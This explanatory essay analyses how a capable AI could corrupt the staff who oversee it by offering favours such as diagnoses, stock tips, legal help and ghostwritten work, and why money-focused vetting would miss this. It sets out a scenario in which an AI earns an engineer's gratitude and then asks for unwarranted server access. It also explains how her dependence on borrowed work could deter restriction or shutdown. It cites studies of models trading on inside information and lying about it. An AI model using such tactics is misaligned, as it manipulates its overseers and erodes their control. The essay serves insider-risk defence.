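# Non-monetary inducements a capable AI could offer insiders

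## Why help can corrupt an insider without leaving a money trail

People decide what an AI system is allowed to access, check its work and maintain the machines it runs on. A capable system might try to win these people over, much as a foreign spy service would, by giving them something they want. Instead of money, it could offer a diagnosis, a stock tip, a legal opinion or a finished piece of software. Organisations that protect secrets, however, have built much of their defence against bribery around the traces that money leaves.

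Imagine that an engineer at an AI developer approves or refuses an AI system's requests for access to other computers. Her son has been ill for a year, and the hospital's diagnosis doesn't explain all his symptoms. She mentions this during a work session. The system suggests a rarer disease and a blood test that would confirm it or rule it out. The test comes back positive, and the boy starts a treatment that works. A month later, the system requests access to a server it has no legitimate reason to use and asks her to skip the usual questions.

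The engineer is an insider, meaning a person whose authorised access or duties let them weaken a safeguard on an AI system. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach the field of AI, reserves the word for people who betray trust. Here it also covers honest staff, because they would receive offers like this one. An inducement is a benefit offered or given so that the recipient will act, or fail to act, against their duty. Because this definition depends on purpose, suggesting the blood test was an inducement if the system did it to have a grateful engineer a month later, but simply good advice if the system did it because it answers medical questions for anyone who asks. The words would be the same in both cases, so nobody reading the conversation that day could tell which it was.

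Either way, the diagnosis was non-monetary help, meaning advice, work or a solved problem that is valuable to the recipient but involves no payment. The engineer is an operator, an insider who works directly with the AI system in sessions the organisation can record. A data centre guard is also an insider, but not usually an operator.

Her duty matters because approvals determine what the system can access. Other staff have duties that limit it too. Reviewers read the system's code and research before anyone relies on them, and a reviewer who approves a bad change lets the system alter the company's software. The staff who guard the hardware control the machines that hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run a copy. Staff who notice something wrong also have a duty to report it, which is the easiest duty to betray because they only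 have to do nothing.

An AI system that can out-diagnose a hospital could still need an engineer's goodwill, because diagnosis takes knowledge and reasoning, while an approval takes her credentials and perhaps a physical key. Opening a locked cage in a data centre takes somebody standing in front of it. A system that could forge the approval or open the cage itself would have no use for her. The danger is therefore limited to a period in which AI systems can give people valuable help but can't yet bypass them. It also presupposes that the system has an aim its developers did not intend, and that wider access would help it achieve that aim.

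Some organisations have a two-person rule, under which a sensitive action goes ahead only if two authorised people agree to it. An engineer who is grateful to an AI for its help then can't approve the action alone. But the rule does little for duties such as reporting, where one person can do harm by staying silent.

### How financial monitoring works

Most known insiders turn after they have joined, according to Martin and Mercer, so screening at hiring misses them. Governments therefore keep checking people they trust. One method is financial monitoring, which examines a person's debts, income, assets and spending for signs that they have taken payment. The United States does this as part of continuous vetting, a wider programme that covers people with security clearances and others in positions of trust.

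Investigators used to reinvestigate clearance holders at fixed intervals of several years. Continuous vetting has largely replaced those reinvestigations, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the system now covers about 948,000 contractor employees, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled. That puts the total near 3.8 million.

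People who apply for a security clearance sign a form that lets the government examine their background then and later. Software compares their details with outside records. *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists seven categories of these records: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit reports and commercial public records. The list does not include social media. ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Process* names three sources for the financial checks: credit reports, the data broker LexisNexis, and FinCEN, the Treasury bureau to which banks report suspicious transactions.

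Standard rules then pick out the entries that matter. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, which runs its own security centre to assess alerts, anything from unusual bank transactions to an arrest may raise one. Officials who decide on clearances count money trouble against a person, and they treat unexplained affluence, such as a standard of living that a salary can't support, as a warning sign in its own right.

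Clearance holders also have to report on themselves. *Foreign Property, Foreign Bank Accounts, and Inherited Assets*, a guide from a jobs site for cleared workers, lists the financial items they must report. People with a Secret clearance must report a bankruptcy or a debt more than 120 days overdue. People with higher clearances must also report any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance or winnings.

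The steps after an alert are slower and involve people. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most of the government's background investigations, first assesses whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing, as DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* explains. Investigators then gather the facts. Finally, adjudicators uphold, suspend or revoke the clearance, the last of four steps in a summary by DCSA (2022). No one can lose a clearance because of an alert alone, because ODNI allows agencies to use alerts only as leads, which somebody must verify before the agency acts.

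There are many alerts, and most are trivial. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, another guide from the same jobs site, puts the rate at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people each quarter, or about 43,000 a quarter for 3.8 million people. The Department of Homeland Security, which must be counting far more loosely, reported over 500,000 alerts in a single quarter. Jamison gives the breakdown as 92 per cent low-risk, 6 per cent medium and 2 per cent high. Even so, DCSA's backlog of alerts that need an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 within one quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

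### Where the trail breaks

Suppose the engineer holds a high-level clearance and a foreign agent pays her $50,000 for the approval. Her bank may report an unusual deposit, her credit report may show that an old debt is gone, and she may start to live beyond her salary. The clearance rules also require her to declare the money, and if she hides it, she creates more evidence for investigators to find. In the Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, a case about a Twitter employee and the Saudi government, prosecutors also charged the employee with obstruction, alleging that he gave the FBI false documents about his payments.

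In the other version she gets the diagnosis, and no bank handles a transaction. Her debts and assets stay the same, and she has no financial gain to declare. A correct diagnosis wouldn't change an entry in any of the seven categories of record, so the software raises no alert. Assessment, investigation and decision begin only after an alert, so however careful those steps are, they can't catch this case.

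It is hard to estimate how much the lack of a money trail hurts the defender. Financial checks look for signs that a person has taken money and for signs that they might need it. Signs of need can still appear when the inducement isn't money. For example, a family's medical bills can turn into overdue debts, which may draw attention before anyone makes an offer. But an engineer with a good salary and good insurance can have a desperately sick child without any sign of it in their credit report.

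It is also unclear how many paid insiders the checks catch. ODNI concedes that no measure, including record checks, is guaranteed to stop a malicious insider, and Martin and Mercer describe personnel security as a field in which many established practices have only a limited basis in evidence. If financial monitoring misses most insiders who take cash, its failure to detect favours matters less than it first appears. Some help, such as a good stock tip, also produces money, which may then show up in the records. And an engineer at a private AI developer who holds no clearance falls outside continuous vetting, whether her reward is a diagnosis or cash. Her employer may have a written record of her conversations with the system, but that is useful only if somebody reads it.

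Cleared staff and capable AI systems already work side by side. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, and notes that AI models now run on classified networks. It lists "cleared personnel", along with documents and networks, among the things these models can access. The paper argues that agencies should treat the AI model as an insider and monitor it as one. In the engineer's case, the model is the recruiter and she is the insider, but the official definition of insider risk it quotes still fits her well. The definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it would apply even if she believed the server access was harmless. The paper lists blackmail, sabotage and lying among the misbehaviour seen in research settings, but not favours, and it cautions that behaviour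 in an adversarial test need not recur once a model is in use.

### The guarded oracle

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised this worry in 1993, long before there were systems that might justify it. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* considered whether people could keep a superhuman machine safe by confining it. It asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with only a narrow channel to masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Vinge argued that, over time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. The prisoner escapes because his masters follow the advice. A favour that makes its recipient grateful works differently, but both mechanisms depend on people finding it hard to ignore a prisoner who is useful to them.

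In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised the AI-box experiment, in which one person played a confined AI and another played its gatekeeper. They talked by text for at least two hours. The first two gatekeepers were both sure they would keep the AI in, and both let it out. The players kept the conversations private, so nobody else knows what persuaded them. If a gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, the AI player could claim to provide one, and both had to treat it as real within the game. But the AI player could not offer the gatekeeper anything of value outside the game. Because the rules banned real help, the experiment can't tell us what an engineer would do to get help for her own son.

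Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the idea its fullest early treatment in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They examined a hypothetical "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, partly because someone has to ask the questions and read the answers. Present-day systems also write software and operate computers, so they have more to offer, and more people have a reason to approve, review or refuse what they do.

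### The OpenAI recording case

Prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

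Prosecutors have not said what the former OpenAI worker wanted the recordings for. They say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January. His lawyers argued that prosecutors had conceded they had no new evidence of trade-secret theft and none that he acted as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting. A judge granted him $1 million bail in November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged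 spying case*. Prosecutors then asked the court to return him to custody, with a hearing on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

No account of the case so far describes an AI system offering this engineer favours. OpenAI did use its own models to work out what the device was and who had planted it, and Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) mentions an accusation that he planned with the help of chatbots. The case is relevant here because it concerns a trusted, well-paid employee and, if the prosecutors are right, an outside party with a job to offer. According to the complaint, physical evidence led to him: the recorder, and camera footage of him near and inside a room he had no authority to enter. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta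 and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers took the case as a sign that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls limit the damage an insider can do, whether the inducement was cash, a job or a diagnosis.

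## Medical help and help with personal problems

An AI system could help the engineer at almost every stage of her son's illness. It could read his scans and test results together, when each hospital department may have looked only at its own. It could suggest a disease that his doctors haven't considered, search for a clinical trial that would accept him, and compare the treatments a specialist proposes. It could also help her fight the insurer. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes an 83-year-old man in Seattle whose public insurance, Medicare, refused three times to cover an injection for his back pain. After the third refusal he learned that an AI system had made the decision. A good appeal cites the pages in the patient's records that show he meets each of the insurer's criteria, and a language model can find them much faster than a tired parent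 can. Such an appeal can still fail, as the man's doctors found when they sent in more documents.

### From the first question to the treatment

Suppose the engineer first types that her son has had fevers and aching joints for a year. The table shows how the case proceeds from there.

| Step | What the AI system can do | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| History | Ask when the fevers come, what else happens and who in the family has had them | The engineer, who must answer accurately |
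| Records | Find the symptoms and results that the first diagnosis leaves unexplained | The hospital, which releases the records |
| Possible diseases | Rank the candidates and name the test that would separate them | Nobody |
| Examination | List what a doctor should look for | A doctor |
| Blood test | Explain why the test is worth doing | A doctor orders it and a laboratory runs it |
| Diagnosis | Interpret the result | A doctor confirms it |
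| Treatment | Compare drugs, doses and side effects | A doctor prescribes and a pharmacy dispenses |
| Payment | Draft an appeal if the insurer refuses | A doctor supports it and the insurer decides |

The third step is the only one the system can do alone, and in the engineer's case it is where the hospital failed. The system can give the boy's mother the idea that everyone else needs to start their part, though it can't treat him itself.

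### Trials with real patients

Most research on AI in medicine does not involve patients. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a review of 4,609 studies on language models in clinical medicine. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients and only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

A study at a Boston clinic comes closest to the sequence in the table. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) asked 100 adults with an urgent-care appointment to chat first with AMIE, a Google system that takes a medical history and suggests diagnoses. A doctor watched each chat by video. The patients then saw a clinician as planned, and eight weeks later the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. Among the 98 who kept their appointments, AMIE had listed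 the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases and ranked it first in 56 per cent. Doctors who weren't told which diagnoses were AMIE's rated them about as highly as the clinicians'. Their safety ratings for the two sets of treatment plans didn't differ significantly either, but they judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

The comparison between AMIE and the clinicians is imperfect because the clinicians received AMIE's transcript before the appointment, which may have helped their diagnoses, while AMIE could not examine anyone. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). The study had no control group, covered one hospital and received funding from Google's parent company (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*,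 2026). The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to up to six.

Google researchers also ran a much larger study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which 13,917 people used the Fitbit app to describe real symptoms to one of five versions of an AI agent. For 517 people who reported a diagnosis from their own clinician, the researchers compared the agent's five best guesses with those of independent clinicians who read the same conversation. When only one of the two was right, it was the agent about 2.6 times as often as the clinician. The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they could not ask questions or see the patient.

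The same study found that versions of the agent that interviewed the user were about 28 per cent more accurate than the version that let the user lead the conversation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a user-led conversation can go. The researchers gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. The AI models, working alone, named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, did better. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. These were older models, including GPT-4o, and the participants weren't ill, but a worried mother could leave things out too.

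Better diagnosis doesn't always improve patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers in Kenya, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without an AI assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other, not a significant difference, although the officers with AI recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so there was little room for improvement, and the officers often didn't take the assistant's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised a serious alert and judged about 92 per cent of its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the officers had followed it fully in under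 20 per cent of those cases.

None of these trials resembles the case of the engineer's son. They mostly covered everyday complaints, for which a family can get help elsewhere. A parent would be most grateful for a rare diagnosis that several doctors had missed, and the evidence on such diagnoses comes from written cases. Microsoft's diagnostic system, which simulates a panel of experts, was more than twice as accurate as generalist doctors on complex cases, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives the system's score as 83 per cent and stresses that this was a simulation.

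*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without. One case was granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85.3 per cent of the students with the model and none of the others diagnosed correctly. But whoever writes a case has already gathered the facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones, which is much of the work of diagnosing a real patient.

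The Boston and Kenyan trials with patients both ran in 2025, and the leading models have improved a great deal since. Today's systems would probably score higher, but they still couldn't do physical checks such as feeling a swollen joint.

### Confident mistakes

The engineer would struggle to tell a good suggestion from a bad one, because language models often sound equally sure of both. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at 11 and 4 per cent. The test used factual questions rather than medical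 consultations, but the spread suggests that a parent's risk of hearing a confident guess depends heavily on which model she uses.

Asking a model how sure it is may not help catch its mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers had chatbots judge the urgency of written psychiatric cases and rate their confidence. The chatbots underrated an emergency 23 times and reported high confidence each time.

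A widely reported test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, found that it underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of emergencies. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* gives the example of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for which the service advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. But the figure rests on only four of the test's 60 written cases, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which reran the test on six leading models. Those models gave an acceptable answer about 82 per cent of the time across all 60 cases, and their scores changed with the required reply format.

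Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa's petition cites parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe, and that the combination killed him (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). In response to the states, OpenAI said it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

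A private lawsuit illustrates the risk of medical advice given without an examination. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a man told ChatGPT he was worried about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was very likely minor and "not something dangerous". Hours later he had a medical emergency. ChatGPT had only his description of the tender spot, which a doctor could have examined. OpenAI responded that its terms rule out using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. No court has yet tested these allegations at trial.

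Bad advice can win somebody over for a while. In a small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between chatbots' answers to patients' questions, but ten laypeople rated all the chatbots favourably. An engineer might be grateful for a wrong diagnosis until a blood test comes back negative. Most advice about a marriage has no such test, so she may never find out that it was bad.

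### Debts, forms, families and loneliness

An AI system could also ease private troubles other than illness. It could rank an insider's debts by interest rate, work out a repayment plan and draft the letters to creditors. It could check a spouse's immigration form against the official guidance and list the missing documents. A parent whose child is falling behind could get a plain explanation of the school's assessment and questions to ask at the next meeting. The system could help a father write to a daughter who no longer speaks to him. Conversation alone might help a lonely night-shift guard.

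Many people already ask AI for help with medical and personal problems, so an operator who mentions her son's illness to the system she works with is doing something ordinary. Around 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health advice, according to OpenAI figures quoted by Digital Health. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from March and April 2026, or roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6 per cent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that health and wellness made up 27 per cent of these requests, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and personal finance 11 per cent. An earlier Anthropic study found that people who ask for interpersonal advice are often at a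 turning point, such as a career change or trouble in a romantic relationship.

There is less evidence about what people gain, and the best of it concerns health. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google offered 5,960 American adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a medical appointment. Participants who got a version designed for the task were more likely to say they felt prepared and confident about what to ask than those who got a plainer chatbot. In the Boston study, patients reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes to AI improved after a single conversation with AMIE. The improvement in attitudes suggests that useful help can make people more favourable towards the technology that provides it.

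Anthropic's counts show what people ask about family and money troubles, but they don't show whether the answers helped. Some of the comfort may come from flattery. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear, in 9 per cent of guidance conversations but 25 per cent of those about relationships. The eight states suing OpenAI allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

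### Help that money may not buy

The name of the right blood test is worth a great deal to the engineer and nothing to her colleagues, whereas a watch is worth roughly the same to anyone who can sell it. The advice also costs almost nothing to produce, while the giver has to pay for the watch. The AI in the Kenyan trial cost about four US cents per patient. Intelligence services have offered medical care to people they wanted to recruit, but they had to choose their targets because somebody had to find and pay the doctors. An AI system could help every operator it works with.

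There may also be some help that money can't buy. The engineer could spend a $50,000 bribe on more appointments for her son, but that wouldn't guarantee that one of the doctors would think of the right disease. Until someone does, she doesn't know which kind of specialist to pay, so the money wouldn't make him better. The AI system might help him by naming the disease in a single sentence.

This argument is easy to overstate, because money does improve the odds by paying for second opinions and genetic tests. And if a public chatbot would have made the same suggestion, she could have got the help just by asking it. With only a language model to help them, the students in the rheumatology trial recognised a disease that none of their classmates spotted. An AI system offers help that money can't buy only if it can do something that no doctor or public model can. That is most plausible for an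 internal model, which a developer uses but has not released. People can already get help with most other personal problems, for example from immigration lawyers and debt advisers. Money can't buy a reconciliation with an estranged daughter, and an AI system can't supply one either, though it can help write her a better letter.

Advice is also harder to trade than a watch. The system can't prove that it knows the right test without naming it, and it can't take that information back afterward. A single diagnosis therefore gives it no leverage over the engineer beyond her gratitude. But if the system reviews her son's symptoms every week and suggests changes for his doctor to consider, she has a reason to protect her access to it for as long as he is ill.

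## Investment, legal, career and software help

An insider whose family is healthy may still want more money, a way out of a bad contract, a promotion or a business of their own, and an AI system could help with all of these. Most of this help has a market price because professionals sell the same services. Models are much better at some kinds of help than others, and only some kinds give the insider a reason to come back.

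### Investment

Financial planning is the most basic kind of investment help. Suppose the engineer has $10,000 in a savings account that pays 4 per cent and owes $10,000 on a credit card that charges 22 per cent. If a model tells her to pay off the card with her savings, and she does so without running up the debt again, she saves about $1,800 a year. A human adviser might charge one or two thousand dollars for a full plan, or about 1 per cent a year of the money they manage. But any public chatbot would tell her to pay off the card, so she would have little reason to feel indebted to this one.

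The models that researchers have tested are bad at forecasting which shares will rise, though such forecasts sound more valuable. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade 56 large American stocks in simulations of 2020, 2022 and 2026. At each decision, a model had access only to headlines already published. From each run's return, Wang subtracted what the portfolio would have earned anyway through its exposure to the market and to common styles, such as growth stocks. The remainder, called alpha, measures skill at picking stocks. For example, if the market beats cash by 12 per cent, a portfolio with half its money in a market fund should beat cash by 6 per cent. If the portfolio beats cash by 7 per cent instead, its alpha is 1 per cent.

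In 91 runs, no model had an alpha that differed significantly from zero, and the average alpha was minus 2.3 per cent a year. Between January and November 2026, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index gained 12.1 per cent, while no model averaged more than 8.1 per cent. A simple trend-following rule that used no forecasts gained 19.0 per cent. In the 2020 crash, the models cut their stock holdings from an average of 69 per cent of their money at the February peak to 14 per cent at the March low, and they bought back late.

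Other tests had mostly similar results. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) compared trading agents with simple bets around company earnings, such as always buying, and found that the agents had no significant advantage. As its title suggests, a model tested on past prices may remember them. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual stocks had moved in 2022, it got the direction right 75 per cent of the time. Such memory doesn't help a model predict future prices. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), most of the eight leading AI systems in Alpha Arena, a set of public trading contests, lost money and traded too much. In the 50-day live test *LiveTradeBench* (2025), models that did well in one market often did not do well in another.

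In one exception, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their simulated account gained 34.5 per cent in under six months, against 14.4 per cent for the index fund. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so the gain isn't evidence that a language model can forecast prices. The account also fell further than the fund did during that period.

Wang tested small and mid-sized models, and the strongest models may do better. Even so, an edge in forecasting is hard to keep. Buying on a good forecast pushes the price toward the forecast, and rivals with similar models soon buy too. An internal model might stay ahead for a few months.

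The engineer would also struggle to tell a skilled adviser from a lucky one. In Wang's runs, the standard error of a year's alpha was about 7.2 percentage points. This error shrinks only with the square root of the number of years, so an adviser who beat the market by 3 points a year through skill would need about 23 years of results to prove it. A single good tip is almost no evidence of skill, since half of the models' 9,101 trades came out ahead over the following five trading days, but she might be just as grateful for a lucky guess.

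Confidential company information is valuable because the share price doesn't reflect it yet. Wang's data show what a few hours' head start is worth. They include 178 headlines about company results that came out after the market had closed. A trader who followed a simple rule, buying shares after good results and betting against them after bad ones, would have made about 1 per cent per trade, or roughly $500 on a stake of $50,000, had it been possible to trade at that day's close. A trader who waited until the next morning would have lost a little. News of a takeover usually moves a share price much further.

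An AI system could give an insider valuable investment tips without any skill at forecasting, because it may work with confidential information such as merger plans, unannounced contracts or its own developer's release dates. But trading on such information is a crime, so an insider who did it would have something to hide, and the system would know about it.

### The merger tip

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could trade on inside information and then lie about it (Hogg, 2023, *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users*). GPT-4 played "Alpha", which managed investments for a fictional firm in financial trouble. Alpha received a message about a coming merger, with a warning that management would not be happy if it traded on the news. It declined to trade at first, but bought the shares after further messages that the firm might not survive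 and that everyone was counting on it. It told its manager that it had relied on market information and internal discussion, and it lied when she asked directly whether it had known about the merger. In the United States, a human trader would risk up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran a version of this scenario on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. No prompt told the models to use the tip or to hide it. Models working alone traded on the tip in 35.4 per cent of runs, and teams of three in 68.2 per cent. When the firm's survival was at stake, the teams' rate rose to 95.6 per cent. After the researchers trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading, the teams' overall rate fell to 37 per cent.

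Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that the model in Apollo's experiment may have been acting out the part it was given, since the prompt supplied both the role and the pressure. Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario with two newer open models and measured which answer each favoured before it gave one. Both favoured hiding the tip more when the manager didn't already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 13 for Qwen 3.6, although the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. This effect doesn't show that the models had a deceptive aim of their own.

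Leading commercial models have misbehaved in other financial simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 worked for a fictional founder who was closing his company. It drafted a reply to an investor that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and later deleted the payment from a spreadsheet at his request. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised the problem and refused to send investors a misleading notice. Claude Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers while running a simulated vending business, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In all these simulations the model was working towards a goal it had been given, and none of them tested whether it would offer an employee a stock tip as a favour.

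### Legal help

Legal help often starts with a document, such as an employment contract. An insider could paste theirs in and ask what happens to their unvested shares if they resign, and the system would find the clause, explain it and suggest better wording. It could also put the events of a dispute with a builder in order and draft a letter demanding repayment, propose a custody schedule to a divorcing parent, or look for missed tax deductions. The insider still has to negotiate, sign, file the papers and perhaps appear in court, where the system can't speak for them.

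The best data come from legal research. *VLAIR*, by the testing company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT, three specialist legal products and a group of lawyers who could not use generative AI on 200 questions about American law. Law firms wrote the questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. ChatGPT scored 80 per cent for accuracy. On the overall score, which also counted citation quality and clarity, the four AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent and the lawyers 69 per cent.

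Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, and today's models would probably score higher. Scores were 14 points lower on questions that involved the laws of more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's average didn't fall. Parents who live in different states, or a worker who owes tax in two countries, would have such questions. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, especially where the answer depended on context and judgement.

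A custody or immigration case may depend on a family's history or an official's discretion, and a test of legal research doesn't measure how well a model handles either. Contract review also requires other skills, such as extracting terms and redlining (marking proposed changes). Vals AI tested four legal products on these skills for an earlier report, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

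Legal mistakes can be hard to spot. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) found that specialist legal tools made things up on at least one query in six. Vals AI mentions more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which legal practitioners filed court papers with invented citations or faulty analysis from AI. Those practitioners knew how to look up a judgment and still didn't catch the errors. The engineer could check that a case exists, but would find it harder to tell whether a later ruling had overturned it.

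American lawyers commonly charge several hundred dollars an hour. At those rates, a contract review might cost $500 to $1,500, an immigration application a few thousand dollars, and a fiercely contested custody case tens of thousands. An AI system could save the insider most of the cost of the contract review, but a smaller share of the cost of the custody case, because much of that money goes to negotiation and hearings.

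### Career help and borrowed work

The simplest career help is for people who want another job. A model can tailor a CV to an advertisement, draft the covering letter and rehearse the interview as often as the applicant wants. A professional might charge a few hundred dollars for the CV and $100 to $300 an hour for coaching. The applicant still has to do well in the real interview, and the benefit may be months away. An engineer who gets a job at another company also leaves the post that made her worth helping. A promotion inside the company suits a scheming system better, because it may give her more authority over what the system can access.

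She might earn that promotion with work that isn't hers. Suppose she has to write a security analysis every month and finds it hard. The system writes one in an hour, she puts her name on it, and her manager is impressed. Next month her manager expects the same standard and gives her a more difficult problem. She has had no practice, so she needs the system again. After a year she may hold a senior job she can't do alone, and everybody would notice if the help stopped.

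A stock tip doesn't tie her to the system in this way, because once she has sold the shares, she keeps the profit whether or not she ever speaks to the system again. If she borrows its work, she needs it to keep supplying more, and stopping would harm her more the longer this goes on. The system doesn't have to threaten her or make a deal with her. She can work out for herself what would happen if somebody restricted it or switched it off, and she may be one of the people who would have to approve that.

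Two things could end this dependence. If her employer encourages staff to use AI and she is open about using it, she has no secret to protect. If a public model writes the analysis just as well, she can switch to that, provided the material isn't too confidential to leave the company. Confidentiality also rules out paying a freelancer, the traditional solution, so an internal model that already has access to the files may be the only ghostwriting help she can use.

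Doing an insider's work for her can also weaken a safeguard directly. If the engineer lets the system write her assessments of its own access requests, nobody is checking those requests, even if she feels no gratitude and thinks she is only saving time.

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how good an AI's work for an insider would be. Its human judges compare what AI agents produce on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out less than a year earlier. The projects include architecture, animation and audio, which few insiders need for their jobs. Models may do better at ordinary office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model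 scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes a task.

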